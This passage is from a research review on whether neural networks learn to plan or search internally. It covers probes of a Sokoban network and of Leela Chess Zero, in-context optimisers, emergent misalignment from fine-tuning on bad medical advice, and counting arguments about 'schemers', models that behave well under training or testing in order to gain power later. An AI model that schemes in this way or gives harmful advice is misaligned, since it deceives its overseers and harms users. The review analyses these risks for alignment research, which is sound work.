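Results for untrained probes varied widely, but the trained ones did better in every layer. In the decoded plans that Bush and colleagues displayed, several routes grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. They compare this to bidirectional search, though this part of the evidence consists of examples.

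Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked without creating an obvious dead end.

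The team also explained why the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. At the start of these circles its plan was worse than at comparable moments (the probe scored 51 out of 100 instead of 68), and during them the plan improved faster than usual. When the team retrained the network with a "wait" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving, it often waited instead of circling. Training evidently rewards the extra computation because a better plan solves more levels. This is selection for performance, and it would occur whether or not planning was the simplest solution.

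### How the network builds its plan

The 2024 study found no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in that sense. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the same network and reached a more positive conclusion about search.

The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, the numbers represent routes. For instance, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a route as follows:

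1. It marks squares next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend each mark one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels that turn corners are weaker, so routes go straight on where they can.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along the route, erasing it and letting another emerge.
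4. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing what the other 37 channels had stored lowered it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for a random 37 of the route channels. After the researchers multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. A network that had only memorised moves would be unlikely to solve a level that much larger.

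Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. It seems to meet the search half of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it generates alternatives, abandons bad ones and chooses between the rest. It is more doubtful that the network meets the other half, which requires an objective represented explicitly inside the system. The route channels behave somewhat like a value function, with positive numbers coming from targets and negative ones from obstacles, but they do not record the penalty for each step. The network favours short routes only because these usually connect a box to its target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. Because this preference exists only in the timing of the search, it is not clearly an explicit objective.

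### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search to find out whether it considers the move it will make on its following turn before choosing its current move. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

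They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. For each, they made a small change to the position that changed Leela's move but barely affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position while replacing its activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. A large effect on Leela's output means the square held information Leela needed.

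Replacing the tenth-layer activations on the square where Leela would land a piece on the move after next reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Leaving out that square, the altered square and the landing square of the current move, the most important square in each puzzle gave an average reduction of only 0.55.

One attention head often carried information from the future landing square to the current one. Setting just that attention value to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe predicted the future move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for probes trained on a network with random weights.

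This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that require looking ahead. They followed only the best line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, so they do not claim to have found search. A network can also contain a procedure without always using it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies the same network and reports in its subtitle that learned priors override look-ahead.

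Again, training gives a more direct explanation than simplicity does. Leela learned to imitate the output of a tree search guided by an earlier network. A network trained to reproduce the results of looking ahead will score better if it can look ahead itself.

### Optimisers inside transformers

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, proposed that transformers trained to predict the next token learn to run an optimiser that nobody designed into them. As the network reads a sequence, it would use gradient descent on an internal loss to fit a small model to the tokens so far, then use that model to predict the next one. The researchers showed that, in theory, a simplified transformer can do this.

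Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4, 8, and the internal model predicts each number by multiplying the previous one by $\Phi$. The training pairs so far are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 8), and the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i(\Phi x_i - y_i)^2$$

At $\Phi = 0$ the gradient is $-(2+8+32) = -42$. A gradient step of size 1/21 gives $\Phi = 2$, so the prediction after 8 is 16. The same prediction can be written as

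$$\tfrac{1}{21}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot 8)$$

This is a sum of earlier answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the current one. Attention without its usual normalisation computes a sum of this form, so one layer can perform the whole step.

If transformers work this way, they meet much of the definition of a mesa-optimiser, since they adjust something to lower a loss. But Taufeeque and colleagues object that fitting a regression is not agentic behaviour. It involves no choice between actions and no outcome to bring about in the world. Jenner and colleagues add that such studies mostly use simple tasks and models trained for research, where one simple algorithm is enough, and that this algorithm is quite different from look-ahead. The hypothesis therefore supports the claim that training can produce internal optimisation, but offers little evidence of planning towards a goal.

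### Why training found these solutions

None of these studies compares a planner with an equally good network that does not plan, so they cannot show that training favoured planning for its simplicity or flatness. In Sokoban, planning goes together with higher scores. Bush and colleagues examined the network at intervals during the first 50 million moves of training and found that its ability to benefit from waiting developed along with its representation of plans.

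Architecture probably helped too. The DRC applies the same kernels to every square and repeats them on every pass, so it needs to learn only once how to extend a route by one square. This fits the argument in the 2019 forum discussion that search is simple to encode mainly for networks with loops. Loops are not essential, though, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has none, and Leela uses none when computing a single move.

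Leela seems to use duplicate attention heads instead of a loop. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread across its 15 layers. When they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information about its future square, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. The heads probably have simpler uses too, but they suggest that a network without loops can learn many versions of a similar operation if these improve its score.

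### General and narrow misalignment

A more direct way to study inductive bias is to find two solutions to one task and measure which the loss landscape favours. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) did this for a language model that had learned to give harmful advice. The paper started from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples from one subject also starts to give harmful answers about others.

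A model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice in about 60 per cent of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not limit the bad behaviour to medicine. The model still became generally misaligned when one example in six was bad. When the data contained enough good advice to eliminate the general misalignment, the model gave bad advice in under 5 per cent of its medical answers.

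Training a model to be harmful only about medicine required a penalty for any change in its answers on other subjects, measured by the KL divergence from the original model. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

The team compared the general and narrow solutions using three kinds of small addition to the model. One was a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the activations in one layer. The others were low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the existing weights. They made three measurements:

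- They scaled each addition up and down and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually needed a smaller addition to do so.
- They mixed in random noise at right angles to the learned weights. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster.
- They removed the penalty from the narrow solution and continued training. It turned back into the general one.

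These results are a good reason to think that this kind of fine-tuning reaches a broad harmful disposition more easily than a narrow one. They do not show that simplicity is the cause, because the general solution also fits the training data better. That better fit would explain the reversion, since training went from a higher loss to a lower one. The noise test may also be slightly unfair to the narrow solution, which is larger and so received more noise if the noise was proportional to the size of the addition, as the formula suggests.

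In the discussion below the post, a member of the team suggested that the general model, which is harmful about everything, does better on medical questions because the narrow model must first recognise a question as medical and incurs a high loss when it fails. For example, if the general model always gives the expected word a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. If the narrow model gives that word a probability of 0.6 in 95 per cent of cases but 0.001 in the rest, its average probability is higher, at 0.57, yet its average loss is 0.83. Another commenter doubted that a language model would often fail to recognise a medical question, and proposed that training may find a good version of a simpler policy sooner. The team had not yet tested the first explanation.

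How broad the general solution is depends partly on what counts as a domain. Soligo told one critic that the team uses "domain" to mean a semantic category, so going from bad medical advice to harmful answers on unrelated subjects counts as crossing domains. A sceptic could reply that both are still advice in a conversation.

The experiment provides no evidence about search, because the researchers counted only harmful answers, and a single fixed vector was enough to produce them. Such a vector can switch on a way of answering that the model learned in pre-training, without adding a goal or planning procedure. The measurements also describe the loss landscape around a pre-trained model, which may already have a concept of "be harmful", whereas a network that starts from random weights has no such concept.

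### Counting arguments

Inductive bias is also central to a dispute about scheming. In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith used the word "schemer" for a model that behaves well during training to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that a great many goals would give a capable model a reason to cooperate with training temporarily, while relatively few would make it do what its developers want for its own sake. If training selects only for good behaviour, a schemer may be the more likely result. Carlsmith favoured a loose version of this argument, in which the number of goals that could lead to scheming is a reason to take it seriously but does not yield a precise probability.

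Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise. For 1,000 new images in ten classes, there are $10^{1000}$ possible sets of labels, and only one is entirely correct. If every function that fits the training data were equally likely, networks would do no better than chance on new images. But even Pakman and colleagues' random networks did far better than chance.

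Critics replied that this refutes a count of functions, but not a count that gives simpler solutions more weight. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a solution's weight, and there are 1,000 scheming goals for each intended one. Schemers are still favoured by about 31 to 1 if a schemer needs 5 more bits than a model with the intended goal, but disfavoured by about 1,000 to 1 if it needs 20 more. The result depends on the number of extra bits, which nobody has measured. That number could be negative if the intended goal is complicated and some other goal is simple.

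Both sides therefore rely on assumptions about inductive bias. The counting argument works only if any bias against scheming goals is too weak to offset their number, and the reply works only if the bias favours the intended behaviour. The success of networks on new images only partly supports the reply, because it shows a bias towards functions that work on new examples like the old ones. A schemer would also do well on such examples, since it behaves well whenever it believes it is being trained or tested, so ordinary generalisation cannot distinguish it from a model with the intended goal.

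If the volume hypothesis is right, it narrows the dispute to how much weight space schemers occupy. The answer might depend on the optimiser. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions. The count assumes that training has already produced a model that can plan and has long-term goals, so it cannot be evidence that training favours such models.

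### When the simpler solution is the wrong one

A preference for simplicity could also lead training away from the intended behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, start from the trade-off between loss and the local learning coefficient. They imagine that the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, but that it has many exceptions and fine distinctions, and that a simpler solution ignores some of them. If the simpler solution's loss is higher by $\Delta L$ and its coefficient is lower by $\Delta\lambda$, a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples prefers it as long as

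$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

Suppose the simpler solution's loss is one nat higher on one example in 1,000, and its coefficient is lower by 100. The simpler solution is then favoured until there are about 1.4 million examples. If the exception occurs once in 10,000 examples, it is favoured until there are about 17 million. Rarer exceptions therefore take more data to learn, however much they matter. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that pruning or rounding a model to fit it on a phone or a robot may make the problem worse, since this also gives up some accuracy for a simpler model.

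The argument depends on SGD making a similar trade as training goes on. Carroll and colleagues (2025), whose study Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues summarise, found some support for this. They trained transformers to do regression on examples in their input, much like the task in which von Oswald and colleagues expected an internal optimiser. The transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. The simpler solution did come first despite its higher loss, but it was also the one that generalised. If the general solution counts as an internal optimiser, then the transformers approached an optimiser early because it was simpler and later moved away from it because the memorising solution had lower loss.

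A simple but wrong solution need not be agent-like. The main example in *You Are What You Eat* is a heuristic that complies with the specification on most training inputs, which is closer to a collection of rules than to a planner. The paper also discusses sub-goals that are useful for many purposes, such as gaining resources, and this is closer to the worry about agents. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that training data may contain such patterns and that large models may learn them. They have not measured the learning coefficient of an aligned or a misaligned system.

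### What each account would need

Under the flat-minima account, training would favour a planner only if it tolerated larger changes to its weights than a set of rules with the same training score. It might not if it plans with a loop, because errors in a reused weight compound. Suppose a network multiplies its input by the same weight $w$ ten times, and the correct output for an input of 1 is 1. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w^{10}-1)^2$, and its curvature at $w = 1$ is 100. If the network uses ten separate weights, each equal to 1, the maximum curvature is 10. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 is stable up to a curvature of 20, so it could settle at the solution with separate weights but not at the loop, even though the loop is the shorter program.

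Real planners may behave differently, and training evidently did not remove planning from the Sokoban network. To test the account, researchers could train planning and non-planning networks to the same score and compare the volumes around them, or their learning coefficients. The closest measurement so far, the comparison of general and narrow misalignment, concerned a disposition rather than a planner and did not hold the loss equal, so the case that flatness favours agents still rests on analogy.

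For the lottery-ticket account to explain a planner, the random starting weights would have to contain the beginnings of one, and training would have to build on these rather than on the beginnings of simpler rules. Bebchuk and Shavit found that training completed patterns that were partly present at the start, but each pattern had only four connections. The Sokoban planner needs parts that start routes, extend them, stop them and choose between them, and these parts are useful mainly together.

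Taufeeque and colleagues found the extension kernels and the mechanism for choosing between routes in four other networks trained from different random seeds. This suggests that the task and the architecture matter more than a lucky initialisation, though a defender of the lottery ticket account could answer that a large enough network always contains a suitable ticket. Pruning a planner, resetting its remaining weights to their initial values and retraining it would show whether the mask preserves the planning mechanism. It would be harder to compare the result with a pruned network that plays equally well by following rules instead of planning, because someone would first have to find one.
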